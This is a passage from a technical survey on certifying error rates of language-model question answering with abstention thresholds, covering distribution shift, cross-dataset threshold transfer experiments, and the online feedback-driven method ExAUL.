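Weighting by embeddings also needs a stronger assumption than covariate shift in the full text, because the chance of a right answer must stay the same for each embedding. Two questions about a drug that differ only in the dose may have almost the same embedding, even though the model answers one correctly and the other wrongly. If the new users ask about the difficult dose more often, the chance of a right answer for that embedding falls, and the weights don't correct for this. The extreme case is a classifier whose only input is the decision to answer. In the table's example, all accepted answers would then have the same weight, and the estimated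 FDR would stay at 8.4%.

Tibshirani and colleagues suggest a simpler approach for shifts that depend on a single known variable. If only the mix of topics changes, each question's weight is its topic's new share divided by that topic's old share, which is easy to estimate. This works exactly for the easy and hard questions above. It fails if a clinic's medical questions are also harder than those in the calibration set.

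Liu and colleagues' method issued a certificate in 583 of 1,024 simulated settings when given the true weights, but in only 8 when it had to estimate them for a fixed set of question groups. None of the certificates was wrong. When they applied the method to a shift from SQuAD to NewsQA, a dataset of questions about news articles, it certified no threshold.

They also prove that some such structure is necessary. With only an upper limit on the weights, no sample size is enough in general to certify both an error rate and an answer rate. A simple case suggests why. Suppose no question occurs twice and nothing in the wording distinguishes the questions the model gets confidently wrong. One group of users asks these questions as often as they appear in the calibration set, and another asks them three times as often. Unlabelled samples from the two groups look the same, even though the shift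 affects only the mix of questions.

### Why unlabelled questions cannot reveal changed facts

Under concept shift, even perfect knowledge of the new questions is not enough. Suppose an operator calibrates a system in January with a target of 10%, and its true FDR is 5%. By June, one of two things has happened:

- In the first world, no relevant facts have changed, and the FDR is still 5%.
- In the second world, elections, company mergers and new laws have made a fifth of the previously right answers wrong. The FDR is 5% + 0.2 × 95% = 24%.

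Users ask the same questions in both worlds, the unchanged model gives the same answers with the same scores, and the January labels are the same. Everything a method can observe therefore has the same distribution in both worlds, however many unlabelled questions it sees, so the method must choose each threshold with the same probability in both. If it keeps the January threshold in the first world, it also keeps it in the second, where the FDR is more than twice the target.

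In a more extreme second world, every answer is wrong, so any rule that ever answers has an FDR of 100%. A method that guarantees an FDR of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ in every world must therefore abstain on every question with probability at least 1 − δ. Because the method cannot distinguish the two worlds, it must abstain just as often when nothing has changed. A useful guarantee must assume that some worlds do not occur, for instance by limiting d.

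The new questions alone cannot justify such a limit. Lin and colleagues make the related point that nobody can estimate the total variation distance in the theorem of Barber and colleagues without the correct answers to the test questions. Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) likewise state in *SHIFT-JEV* that no guarantee is possible for unseen shifts. They study language models that choose from a fixed list of options, and they certify a separate threshold for each known type of input. They apply the stricter of two certified thresholds to an unfamiliar input, and for such inputs they report only how often the error rate exceeded the target.

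Monitoring unlabelled data can still detect many other shifts. In the table, the answer rate falls from 74% to 56%, which an operator would notice. Saeed and colleagues compared the model's recent choices with its usual ones and could detect 95% to 99% of changes in how often each option was correct. But the answer rate and the model's choices are identical in the two worlds above, so such monitoring cannot distinguish them.

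With a few new labels, the operator can distinguish the two worlds. If the operator checks 50 randomly chosen answers that the system gave in June, they would find six or more errors about 4% of the time in the first world and about 99% of the time in the second. Methods that learn from user feedback collect such labels continuously.

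## Experiments with calibration and test questions from different sources

Operators rarely have labels for new questions, but researchers can use a second labelled dataset to stand in for them. They choose a threshold on one source, apply it to the other, and count the wrong answers. These experiments measure how much the error rate rises for particular pairs of sources, whereas the bounds in the previous section give the most it can rise.

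### One reading model and six datasets

In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) ran an early experiment of this kind with BERT, a language model far smaller than current ones. They trained it on SQuAD to find answers in a passage, then tested it on 4,000 SQuAD questions mixed with 4,000 from one of five other datasets. They counted an answer as right only if it matched a reference answer exactly. BERT got 81% of the SQuAD questions right, but only 18% to 48% of those from the other datasets.

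BERT's probabilities did not fall enough to reflect this. Answers with a probability of 0.6 were right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and about 45% of the time elsewhere. Kamath and colleagues therefore trained a separate model, called a calibrator, to predict whether BERT's answer was right. Its inputs were BERT's five highest probabilities and the lengths of the passage and the answer. They trained one version only on SQuAD questions and another on SQuAD questions plus 1,600 from a third dataset that was not part of the test. The table shows the share of questions BERT could answer at a given accuracy when each score was used to choose which to answer, averaged over 20 combinations of datasets.

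| Confidence score | Answered at 80% accuracy | Answered at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BERT's own probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and a third dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking of right above wrong answers | 74.9% | 66.6% |

When all test questions came from SQuAD or all came from the other dataset, the calibrator ranked answers only slightly better than BERT's probabilities did, so its main benefit was making scores comparable between sources. Passage length helped with this because it differs a lot between datasets. Without passage length, the share of questions the system could answer at 80% accuracy fell from 56.1% to 51.7%.

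Kamath and colleagues chose the threshold from the test results, at the point where 80% of accepted answers were correct, rather than calibrating it on one dataset and applying it to another. The FDR is therefore 20% by construction, and only the answer rate is a finding. As Wang and colleagues point out, a score that ranks errors well does not by itself guarantee the error rate of the accepted answers. A threshold calibrated on SQuAD for a 20% target would have accepted nearly every answer, because BERT is wrong on only 19% of SQuAD questions. On the mixed questions, about 40% of those answers would have been wrong.

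Some of those errors come from the labels. In a sample of 100 confident errors from the runs with TriviaQA as the unfamiliar dataset, 62 were valid alternative answers or differed only slightly from the reference.

### Answer sets across school subjects

Two later studies applied a threshold calibrated on one subject to questions from another, but they measured the coverage of answer sets, not the FDR, so neither shows how often a single displayed answer is wrong.

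Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering*, calibrated LLaMA-13B on one of 16 MMLU subjects and tested it on another, aiming for 90% coverage. Coverage fell to about 83% when they calibrated on high school computer science and tested on business ethics. It stayed closer to 90% between related subjects, such as anatomy and clinical knowledge. Any one pair is weak evidence. If each subject has about 100 questions, measured coverage varies by about 4 percentage points by chance, and some of the 240 pairs could show a large gap for that reason alone.

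Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SConU*, repeated the exercise on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. They allowed the sets to miss the right answer 28% of the time, but for some pairs of subjects the sets missed it much more often. To address this, they test whether each new question fits the calibration set. The system compares the model's uncertainty on the new question with its uncertainty on the calibration questions, and declines the question if it ranks among the most uncertain. With 99 calibration questions and a significance level of 5%, the system declines if four or fewer of them have an uncertainty at least as high as the new question's.

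The cutoff is the same for every new question, so the test amounts to an abstention threshold chosen without labels. It removes questions on which the model is unusually uncertain but keeps those on which it is confidently wrong. A stricter version, SConU-Pro, counts only calibration questions whose answer sets contained the correct answer. Wang and colleagues report that in their experiments, miss rates stayed within the allowed level after this filtering, both within and across subjects. The test does not guarantee this, because a question can have an ordinary level of uncertainty and still come from a different source.

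### SHIFT-JEV's certificate

Saeed and colleagues measured the FDR itself. For SHIFT-JEV, they fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B to choose from numbered options in four original tasks: sorting news stories by topic, judging sentiment, answering yes-or-no questions about a passage, and answering school science questions.

The confidence score comes from a small model trained to predict errors. Its inputs include how evenly the language model spreads its probability, how many options there are, and how much probability goes to valid option numbers. For the smaller model, they also include whether the choice changes when the options are reordered. SHIFT-JEV then sets the threshold in three steps:

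1. It splits the calibration questions into two halves.
2. It uses the first half to fit the score and to propose up to eight thresholds, ordered from strict to lenient.
3. It runs fixed-sequence testing on the second half, using the exact binomial bound with δ = 0.1.

This is valid because the second half does not affect the thresholds or their order. Saeed and colleagues state the guarantee for exchangeable questions, but the binomial count needs i.i.d. questions, as it does in CIC. The certificate covers only sources that have their own calibration labels.

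### Nine shifts at a target of 10%

Saeed and colleagues then applied the thresholds to nine altered sources:

- Three have new subject matter: bank customers' messages with 77 possible intents (Banking77), financial tweets with 20 topics, and MMLU.
- Two contain news stories in which some topics are up to 10 or 100 times as common as others.
- One, CLINC150, consists of user requests, half of which fit only the option "none of the above".
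- Three keep the original questions but reorder the options, reword them, or add a near-duplicate of one.

Each model was trained three times, which gives 27 tests per method. The table shows the average answer rate, the average error rate among answers given, and the number of tests in which the error rate exceeded 10%. The first two methods use thresholds calibrated on the original tasks and two extra datasets that serve as examples of distribution shift.

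| Method | 0.6B: answered | Error rate | Tests above 10% | 4B: answered | Error rate | Tests above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest option probability | 43.4% | 16.0% | 15 | 55.5% | 7.7% | 5 |
| Learned score from the probabilities and number of options | 37.9% | 6.4% | 5 | 55.8% | 4.8% | 3 |
| Full SHIFT-JEV | 33.3% | 5.2% | 4 | 60.1% | 6.2% | 6 |
| SHIFT-JEV score, stricter of two thresholds for every question | 32.8% | 5.8% | 3 | 52.7% | 3.8% | 2 |

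The first two scores rank errors almost equally well within each source, yet on the smaller model the plain probability exceeds the target three times as often as the learned score. Saeed and colleagues suggest that a probability of 0.7 means something different with 4 options than with 77, and that the learned score can account for the number of options. Passage length plays a similar role in Kamath and colleagues' work. But on Phi-4-mini without fine-tuning, the learned score exceeded 10% in two of nine tests, while the plain probability did so in none.

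SHIFT-JEV's stricter threshold for unfamiliar questions barely changed the results. Applying it to every question worked best, but Saeed and colleagues found that rule by analysing the same tests and say it needs confirmation.

They also tried answering only when a conformal set with 90% coverage contained a single option. With this rule, the smaller model answered 53.6% of questions and got 24.5% of those wrong, which shows that a coverage guarantee implies little about the FDR.

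Error rates differ widely between sources. The averages obscure this, partly because a source counts as 0% when the system answers none of its questions. Three sources from one run of the smaller model, using the learned score from the table's second row, illustrate the differences.

| New source | Answered | Error rate among answers given |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 18.2% | 27.3% |
| News stories, topics up to 10 times as common | 87.3% | 5.4% |
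| Banking77 | 0% | no answers |

The average error rate in that run was 8.2% over all nine sources but 10.5% over the seven on which the system answered anything. The threshold failed on MMLU. The error rate on the news stories met the target largely because they are easier than the original tasks taken together. The system was right to abstain on Banking77, where 30% to 60% of even the model's most confident choices were wrong.

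Saeed and colleagues also simulated streams of questions that changed source midway, with monitors that switched to a stricter threshold after an alarm. On MMLU, this cut the share of streams above the target from 98% to 44% for the smaller model, but only from 100% to 84% for the larger one. Detecting the change was not enough to determine how strict the new threshold should be.

The worst case came when Saeed and colleagues, in an evaluation separate from the 27 tests, deleted the correct option from the list. Both models still answered about 60% of the questions, and because every remaining option was wrong, the FDR was 100%.

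At a target of 5%, full SHIFT-JEV never exceeded the limit, but it answered almost no questions. In five of the six runs, it certified no threshold even for the original tasks, which had only 400 questions in the second half of their calibration set.

### Adapting to the new source

When labels from a new source arrive, SHIFT-JEV retrains the model on 300 of them. It keeps the update only if accuracy improves on 80 held-out questions without falling much on earlier sources. It uses another 160 questions to certify a threshold. The table compares one run before and after this process. The "before" figures come from the simulated streams and the "after" figures from separate held-out questions, so small differences between them mean little.

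| Source | Model | Before: answered | Before: error rate | After: answered | After: error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77 | 0.6B | 0% | no answers | 0% | no answers |
| Banking77 | 4B | 0% | no answers | 0% | no answers |
| Financial tweets | 0.6B | 0% | no answers | 1.2% | 40% |
| Financial tweets | 4B | 0% | no answers | 7.3% | 27.3% |
| CLINC150 | 0.6B | 4.6% | 8.6% | 44.5% | 4.5% |
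| CLINC150 | 4B | 0% | no answers | 67.0% | 3.5% |

The experiment on CLINC150 clearly succeeded. On Banking77, retraining raised the smaller model's accuracy from under 20% to 56%, but that was still too low to certify any threshold at 10%.

The smaller model got about 2 of 5 accepted tweets wrong, and the larger one about 6 of 22. These error rates exceed the 10% target, but the counts are small and the certificate is probably not at fault. Certifying a 10% target takes at least 22 error-free answers, or 14% of the 160 calibration questions, so a threshold that accepts only 1.2% of tweets is very unlikely to have passed. When assigning questions to known sources, the system probably mistook a few tweets for questions from another source and applied that source's more lenient threshold. The guarantee for each source does not cover such mistakes.

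On the original tasks, the retrained smaller model answered 64.5% of questions with an error rate of 11.6%. That is about 30 errors in 258 answers, and a rule with a true FDR of 10% would make at least that many errors about one time in five. The larger model answered 85.7% of questions with an error rate of 4.7%.

### Thresholds that let too many errors through

A threshold can fail when the prompt changes, even if the questions stay the same. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) calibrated Qwen3-4B for a 10% target on ARC-Challenge, a set of 1,172 school science questions, and then changed only the prompt. With more formal wording, the error rate was 7.8% and the system answered 90.0% of questions, much as before. With a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, the system answered 67.4%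 of questions under the old threshold, and 20.3% of those answers were wrong. Recalibrating on the new prompt reduced the error rate to 6.7%, but it also reduced the answer rate to 36.0%.

Salem and colleagues attribute the failure to more uncertain answers under the reasoning prompt. Greater uncertainty explains why the system answered fewer questions, but not why it made more errors on those it answered. The new prompt must also have made confident answers less reliable. An operator who rewrites a prompt to improve a system should therefore recalibrate the system afterwards.

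Changing the model can have a similar effect. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) examines a method that splits a generated text into claims and deletes those with low scores. The paper sets the threshold on claims written by GPT-4, applies it to text from open models, and concludes that the filtering is not robust. The error rate in this paper concerns claims within a text, not whole answers.

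*CrystalJev* (2026) measures the batch FDR directly. It uses the same kind of selection as conformal alignment to pick crystal structures that are likely to be stable. At a target of 10%, calibrating on data from an existing database gave batch FDRs of 24% and 21% with two prediction models. Calibrating on a random sample closer to the new candidates gave 10% and 11%. In a separate test, where the shift was between successive rounds of candidates, reweighting did not help. The median batch FDR over 25 prediction models was 10% without weights and 12% with them.

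Such failures can be expected in language tasks partly because models can be overconfident in one field and underconfident in another. *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains* (2026) found language models underconfident when extracting facts from structured drug labels and overconfident on free-text radiology reports. The study calibrates each field separately. A threshold calibrated on drug labels would probably be too lenient for radiology reports, and one calibrated on radiology reports would probably be too strict for drug labels.

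### Thresholds that held because they had room to spare

A cautious threshold can keep error rates within the limit despite some shift. *CARE* (2026) controls how often medical summaries leave out important content, with a limit of 15%. It applies the threshold from each of five datasets to the other four. The omission rate stayed within the limit in 19 of the 20 cases and reached 15.5% in the other. *CARE* attributes this to omission rates that were well below the limit on the original datasets, and still recommends recalibration. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) studies replacing doubtful details in long texts with vaguer statements. It also reports error rates broadly in line with the targets after a move from one benchmark to another, though worse than on the original benchmark.

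In Salem and colleagues' experiment with question difficulty, such a margin ran out. They calibrated on equal shares of easy, medium and hard ARC questions, then tested on a mix that was 50% hard and 17% easy. The unshifted figures come from random splits of the same dataset.

| Model | Average error rate, unshifted | Trials above 10% | Average error rate, harder mix | Trials above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
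| Qwen3-4B | 7.0% | 11% | 9.9% | 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.7% | 9% | 8.6% | 32% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 5.4% | 9% | 5.1% | 15% |

On average, all three models still met the target. But the method is meant to keep the error rate below 10% for 95% of calibration sets, and Qwen's error rate exceeded 10% in nearly half of the trials. Even without a shift, 9% to 11% of trials exceeded that limit, partly because of test noise and partly because Salem and colleagues, like COIN in practice, search 100 thresholds at the full δ without correcting for multiple tests.

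Difficulty was defined by the model's own uncertainty, which might exaggerate the effect. When it was defined by another model's uncertainty instead, the error rate exceeded 10% in 31% to 39% of trials. Using a separate threshold for each level of difficulty largely solved the problem for Qwen and Llama, with at most 2% of trials above the target under either definition.

More calibration data shrinks the margin between the calibration error rate and the target. At a 10% target and δ = 0.05, a threshold that accepts 200 calibration answers can pass with at most 12 errors, or 6%. One that accepts 5,000 can pass with an error rate of about 9.3%. If a shift adds 3 percentage points to both, the error rates become 9% and 12.3%. Collecting more labels from the original source can therefore produce a threshold that lets the model answer more questions but leaves less margin for a shift.

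### Thresholds that held because the system stopped answering

Salem and colleagues also calibrated on MMLU-Pro and tested on ARC, again with a target of 10%. Llama-3.1-8B answered 28.8% of the ARC questions, compared with 69.5% when calibrated on ARC. Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B answered none. The results for this transfer include answer rates but not error rates, so Llama's error rate could be above or below the target.

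Salem and colleagues interpret the two models' failure to answer as a sign of a large shift in their scores. But they note elsewhere that models of this size are too weak to answer more than a tiny share of MMLU-Pro at 10%, so a simpler explanation is that there was hardly any threshold to transfer. The change of dataset also cannot be the only reason their system answered nothing when transferred from Natural Questions to TriviaQA, because it answered nothing even when they calibrated it on TriviaQA itself. Liu and colleagues' method, by contrast, explicitly reported that it had certified no threshold for the move from SQuAD to NewsQA.

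For Llama, a modest number of ARC labels was more useful for calibration than all of MMLU-Pro. With 25 labels, the system could not certify any answers, since a 10% target at δ = 0.05 requires at least 29 error-free answers. It answered 27.7% of questions with 50 labels, 55.9% with 100, and 70.4% with 500. Adding the MMLU-Pro questions to those 500 labels reduced the answer rate to 41.7%, presumably because the harder questions introduced errors that are less common on ARC.

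### How much a few pairs of datasets can establish

A single clear failure shows that a guarantee does not always carry over to new sources. Successes are much weaker evidence of how often it will. Even if *CARE*'s 20 transfers were independent and chosen at random, one failure in 20 would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 22% at 95% confidence. The transfers are not independent, because each of the five datasets appears in eight of them, and benchmarks are not a random sample of the settings where people use language models.

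Most pairs of datasets also differ in several ways. MMLU-Pro and ARC differ in subject, difficulty and number of options, so a change in the error rate between them can't be attributed to any one of these. Salem and colleagues' prompt experiment is easier to interpret because the questions and the model stayed the same. Moving a threshold from hard questions to easy ones tends to reduce the number of answers given, while moving it from easy to hard tends to reduce accuracy, so a test in one direction is a poor guide to the other.

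A useful transfer test needs the error rate and answer rate on the new source, both when the system is calibrated on the original source and when it is calibrated on the new one. The second pair of rates shows whether the target error rate was attainable on the new source. The error rate on the original source is also worth reporting, because it shows how far below the target the system was before the source changed.

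In the threshold-transfer experiments, the language models whose size is reported have between 0.6 and 13 billion parameters. Larger models may have scores that are more comparable across subjects, but they make fewer errors, so testing them at a strict target takes more labelled questions. None of these experiments transfers a threshold from one language to another, or from one year's questions to the next year's.

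## Guarantees without the i.i.d. assumption: learning from user feedback

When the questions change, new labels are needed, and a chatbot can get them from its users. In *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, Lee, Jung and Park (2025) propose ExAUL, which uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to adjust the confidence threshold after every question. Unlike the proofs for the SGen methods, which Lee and Park also worked on and which need i.i.d. questions, ExAUL's proof makes no assumption about where the questions come from. But it limits the share of wrong answers only over a long run of questions.

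### A precursor that counts every question

Gibbs and Candès took a similar approach to prediction sets in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). Suppose the target is for at most 10% of sets to miss the right answer. After each question, the method uses feedback on whether the set missed to adjust a control level. A miss moves the level by 0.009 towards larger sets, and a hit moves it back by 0.001, so nine hits cancel one miss. At one end of the level's range, the set contains every possible answer and cannot miss, so the level can't keep moving in that direction.

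Because the level stays within a range about 1 wide, the adjustments after hits and misses must nearly cancel out. Over 10,000 questions, the miss rate can exceed 10% by at most about one percentage point, whatever the questions are. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this guarantee as weaker than the usual one because coverage holds only on average over the stream.

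An abstaining system can't use the method without changes, because the method controls coverage over all questions, not the FDR. The method also requires the outcome for every question, but when the system says "I don't know", the user has no answer to rate.

### What happens in each round

ExAUL works through T questions, one per round:

1. A question arrives, the model generates an answer, and the system computes its confidence score, which is at least 0 and below 1.
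2. ExAUL draws a threshold at random from a fixed list, using its current probabilities for the thresholds on that list.
3. The system gives the answer if the score reaches the threshold and otherwise says "I don't know".
4. If the system answered, the user rates the answer as right or wrong.
5. ExAUL updates the probabilities.

The list includes a threshold of 1, which no score can reach, so drawing it always leads to an abstention.

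An adversary may choose the questions and their correct answers. It knows every earlier threshold and can react, for example by asking more questions on a topic where the system was confidently wrong. But it does not see the threshold drawn in the current round. If it did, it could pick a question the model gets wrong whenever the system was about to answer, and one the model gets right whenever the system was about to abstain.

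### Excess errors over the run

With arbitrary questions, there is no fixed distribution that could define a probability of error. The FDR in this setting is therefore the share of wrong answers among those the system actually gave during the run. Lee, Jung and Park bound the cumulative violation:

V = wrong answers given − ε × answers given.

If the target is 10%, 120 errors in 1,000 answers are a violation of 20, because the target allows 100 errors. For a target ε and a violation V over N answers, the FDR is ε + V/N. A negative violation means the FDR is below the target.

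ExAUL keeps the violation to at most a constant times √T. Whether this makes the excess FDR small depends on how many answers the system gives. The table assumes a violation of 2√T.

| Questions | Violation | Excess FDR if the system answers half of them | Excess FDR if it gives 10√T answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 200 | 200/5,000 = 4 points | 200/1,000 = 20 points |
| 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 2,000/500,000 = 0.4 points | 2,000/10,000 = 20 points |

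The excess shrinks to zero only if the number of answers grows faster than √T. If the model is always wrong, ExAUL learns to abstain, but the few answers it gives first are all wrong, so the FDR is 100% even though the violation is small. Lee, Jung and Park acknowledge that their FDR bound is uninformative in such cases.

### The loss

ExAUL assigns each round a loss that depends on a weight λ, which Lee, Jung and Park set to √T. The last column gives the values for 30,000 questions and a target of 10%.

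| Outcome | Loss | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | (1 + λε)/(1 + λ) | 0.105 |
| Wrong answer | λ/(1 + λ) | 0.994 |

The penalty for abstaining is a little more than a tenth of the penalty for an error, so answering is the better choice when the chance of error is below about 10.6%. This cutoff applies to the least certain answers that pass the threshold, while the FDR target applies to the average error rate over all answers given.

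The difference can be large. Suppose half of the questions have high scores and a 2% error rate, 30% have medium scores and a 12% error rate, and the rest have low scores and a 40% error rate. Answering the first two groups would give an FDR of 5.75%, well within the target. But the loss is lower if the learner answers only the first group, because the second group's 12% error rate is above 10.6%. A learner that minimises this loss therefore tends to have an FDR below its target and to decline questions it could have answered.

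### From regret to violation

In online learning, the study of algorithms that must decide before they see the outcome, regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best single threshold, chosen in hindsight for the same questions. The central lemma of Lee, Jung and Park turns any upper bound on regret into an upper bound on the violation. A short proof compares ExAUL with the threshold that always abstains. Here N is the number of answers ExAUL gave, and W is the number of those that were wrong. We multiply all losses by 1 + λ to remove the fractions.

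1. Always abstaining costs 1 + λε in each of the T rounds.
2. ExAUL pays the same amount in the T − N rounds where it abstained, plus λ for each of its W errors.
3. ExAUL's total minus the total for always abstaining is therefore λW − N(1 + λε), which equals λV − N.
4. The best threshold has a total loss no higher than that of always abstaining, so this difference is at most (1 + λ) times the regret.

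Rearranging gives

V ≤ (1 + 1/λ) × regret + N/λ.

With λ = √T, the last term is at most √T. If the regret is of order √T, then so is the violation.

The regret is measured on the questions that ExAUL received, although an adversary might have asked others if the system had used a different threshold. Low regret is therefore less informative about how the system would have done with another threshold. The bound on violation still holds, because always abstaining has the same loss on any questions.

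### One rating, many thresholds

Algorithms for this kind of problem usually learn only about the option they tried. With 1,000 thresholds, they would need a very long run. ExAUL also learns about every other threshold on the same side of the score as the one it tried, because they all lead to the same decision. Lee, Jung and Park call this feedback unlocking.

Take five thresholds, a target of 10% and a run of 10,000 questions.

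| Threshold | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current probability | 10% | 20% | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| Decision at a score of 0.6 | answer | answer | answer | abstain | abstain |

ExAUL draws the threshold 0.25, so the system answers, and the user gives a thumbs-down. The loss is 0.990. The system would have given the same wrong answer at thresholds 0 and 0.5, so all three thresholds get this same loss.

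ExAUL then divides the loss by the total probability of those three thresholds (60%) plus a small constant that keeps the result from becoming extreme. This gives an estimated loss of 1.63. The division makes up for the rounds in which ExAUL draws from the other side and learns nothing about these thresholds. ExAUL multiplies the weight of each threshold by e^(−η × estimated loss), where the learning rate η is about 0.0127. This lowers the three weights by about 2%, and ExAUL then rescales all the weights so that they add up to one.

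The next table compares the possible outcomes of this round.

| Outcome | Thresholds that lose weight | Chance of answering the next question with a score of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer, thumbs-up | none | 60.0% |
| Answer, thumbs-down | 0, 0.25 and 0.5 | 59.5% |
| "I don't know" | 0.75 and 1 | 60.1% |

A thumbs-up changes nothing, because a right answer has zero loss. The system becomes stricter after complaints and slightly more lenient after each abstention.

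The last row requires no user rating. Formally, Lee, Jung and Park set the feedback to "wrong" after an abstention, because "I don't know" does not match the reference answer, but the loss then multiplies this feedback by zero. This leaves a fixed penalty for abstaining, which is the same for every threshold above the score and does not depend on whether the hidden answer was right. The proof therefore uses only information that the system has.

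ExAUL discards some information. After it answers, the loss of the thresholds that would have abstained is also known, because abstaining always incurs the same loss. ExAUL could therefore update all five thresholds, but it updates only three.

### What the bound allows

For a list of H thresholds, Lee, Jung and Park prove that with probability at least 1 − δ over ExAUL's own random draws, the regret is at most

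4√(T ln H) + (1 + √(T/ln H)) × ln(2/δ).

With 1,000 thresholds, 30,000 questions and δ = 0.05, this is about 2,070. If the system answers half of the questions, the violation is at most about 2,170, which is 14.4% of its 15,000 answers. For a target of 10%, the proven limit is therefore about 24%. Reducing the excess to one percentage point would take about 6 million questions.

Without unlocking, the bound would contain an extra factor of about √H and would exceed 40,000 in this example, even though the regret over 30,000 questions can't be more than 30,000. Lee, Jung and Park already used unlocking when they called the method ExSUL, as in *From Bandit Regret to FDR Control*. One earlier version of their proof covered only sequences fixed in advance, and its bound on the excess FDR shrank as 1/T^(1/4), much more slowly than 1/√T.

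Limiting the violation is easy if usefulness doesn't matter. Following an idea from Gibbs and Candès, one could raise the threshold by 0.009 after each wrong answer, lower it by 0.001 after each right one, and leave it unchanged after an abstention. The threshold's net change is then 0.01 times the violation. Once the threshold reaches 1, the system stops answering, and it never resumes because abstentions don't change the threshold. The threshold therefore cannot exceed 1.009, and the violation stays below about 101 for a run of any length.

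ExAUL's regret bound also limits how much the system can abstain. If some fixed threshold would have had an FDR of r, below the target ε, then over a long enough run ExAUL gives at least about a fraction 1 − r/ε of the answers that threshold would have given. For example, if r is 5% and ε is 10%, ExAUL gives at least about half of them.

### Simulations on Natural Questions and TriviaQA

Lee, Jung and Park tested ExAUL with GPT-5.4 and LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct. In place of user ratings, they used GPT-5.4-nano's comparisons of the answers with the reference answers. They used self-consistency as the confidence score. The table gives the FDR, for a target of 20%, on 30,000 questions drawn at random from Natural Questions.

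| Method | GPT-5.4 | LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 28.2% | 44.8% |
| Learn from ratings without unlocking | 24.6% | 34.4% |
| ExAUL | 18.1% | 19.9% |
| Learn whether the model's answer was right even after abstaining | 16.6% | 17.2% |

The algorithm met the target only when it used unlocking. The method in the last row has more information than any real system would get, and Lee, Jung and Park use it as an upper limit on performance. It ended furthest below the target, as expected from a loss that favours strict thresholds.

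In a test on single claims from longer texts, GPT-5.4-nano answered questions from ASQA, a dataset that calls for several sentences per answer, and split its answers into 3,528 claims. Of these claims, 47.8% were wrong, and the target FDR was 30%. Both methods met the target but withheld most of the claims. ExAUL had an FDR of 25.4% and withheld 68.2%. The learner with full information had an FDR of 21.1% and withheld 73.8%, so more information led to fewer answers.

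### When the questions change during the run

In the main shift experiments, the questions switched once from one dataset to the other, alternated in blocks of 3,000, or changed gradually. Lee, Jung and Park also switched between these datasets and MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. They report that the FDR stayed close to the target in all four medical tests and that the system abstained more after a switch to medical questions.

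Unequal mixes of the two datasets were harder for ExAUL. The table gives its FDR over 60,000 questions, with a target of 10%. In the first two rows, questions from both datasets arrived in random order. In the last two, all the TriviaQA questions came first.

| Order and model | 20% Natural Questions | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed, GPT-5.4 | 7.0% | 8.7% | 10.5% | 13.8% |
| Mixed, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 8.2% | 9.3% | 10.8% | 13.0% |
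| TriviaQA first, GPT-5.4 | 7.2% | 8.3% | 9.3% | 11.1% |
| TriviaQA first, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 8.4% | 9.4% | 10.7% | 12.4% |

Lee, Jung and Park attribute the high values to the difficulty of Natural Questions rather than a failure of the learner. But the guarantee is meant to hold for any questions, so difficulty alone cannot justify an FDR of 13.8%. The short run is a better defence, because the theorem would allow the FDR to exceed its target by about 5 points even if the system answered all 60,000 questions.

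Ties in the confidence score were part of the problem. On Natural Questions, 44.5% of GPT-5.4's answers tied at the highest possible score, and 14.8% of those were wrong. No threshold can separate tied answers, so at a target below 14.8% ExAUL moves towards always abstaining. The measured FDR then depends on the few answers it gives along the way and can exceed the target, although the violation stays small. A score with fewer ties would help, but a larger dataset would not.

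To test the effect of a worse score, Lee, Jung and Park replaced a random half of the scores with noise. The FDR stayed near the 20% target, but the system answered fewer questions.

### A simulated user and a simulated adversary

In the interactive test, one copy of GPT-5.4-mini simulated a user who asked up to ten questions about a SQuAD passage before moving to a new one, and another copy judged the answers. In an earlier version of this test with GPT-3.5-Turbo, the FDR fluctuated as topics changed but stayed below the 25% target over 15,000 questions.

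In the adversarial test, GPT-5.4-mini was given a record of which earlier questions the system had answered and whether the answers were right. It was instructed to pick questions that would make the system accept wrong answers and reject right ones. Lee, Jung and Park report that ExAUL also controlled the error rate in this test.

This adversary knew neither the algorithm nor the confidence scores, so it was much weaker than the one in the theorem. Lee, Jung and Park describe it as a realistic stand-in for the worst case. The test suggests that a moderately clever user can't easily defeat ExAUL, but the protection against stronger adversaries comes from the proof and is subject to the slack in its bound.

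### A long run compared with a single calibration

The promises of the main methods differ in what they assume and in whom they protect.

| | Binomial bound, calibrated once | Conformal alignment | ExAUL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | i.i.d. before and after launch | Exchangeable, given the rest of the batch | Any sequence |
| Labels | Before launch | Before the batch | After every answer |
| What the proof limits | The FDR of one fixed rule | The average share of wrong answers in a batch | The share of wrong answers over the whole run |
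| Source of chance | The calibration set | The calibration set and the batch | ExAUL's random draws |

A single calibration provides a certificate before the first user arrives. ExAUL, by contrast, learns from users as it runs. It starts with equal probabilities for all thresholds, so at first it gives an answer with a score of 0.6 about 60% of the time, whether or not such answers tend to be right. Early users may therefore get wrong answers that it would later learn to withhold.

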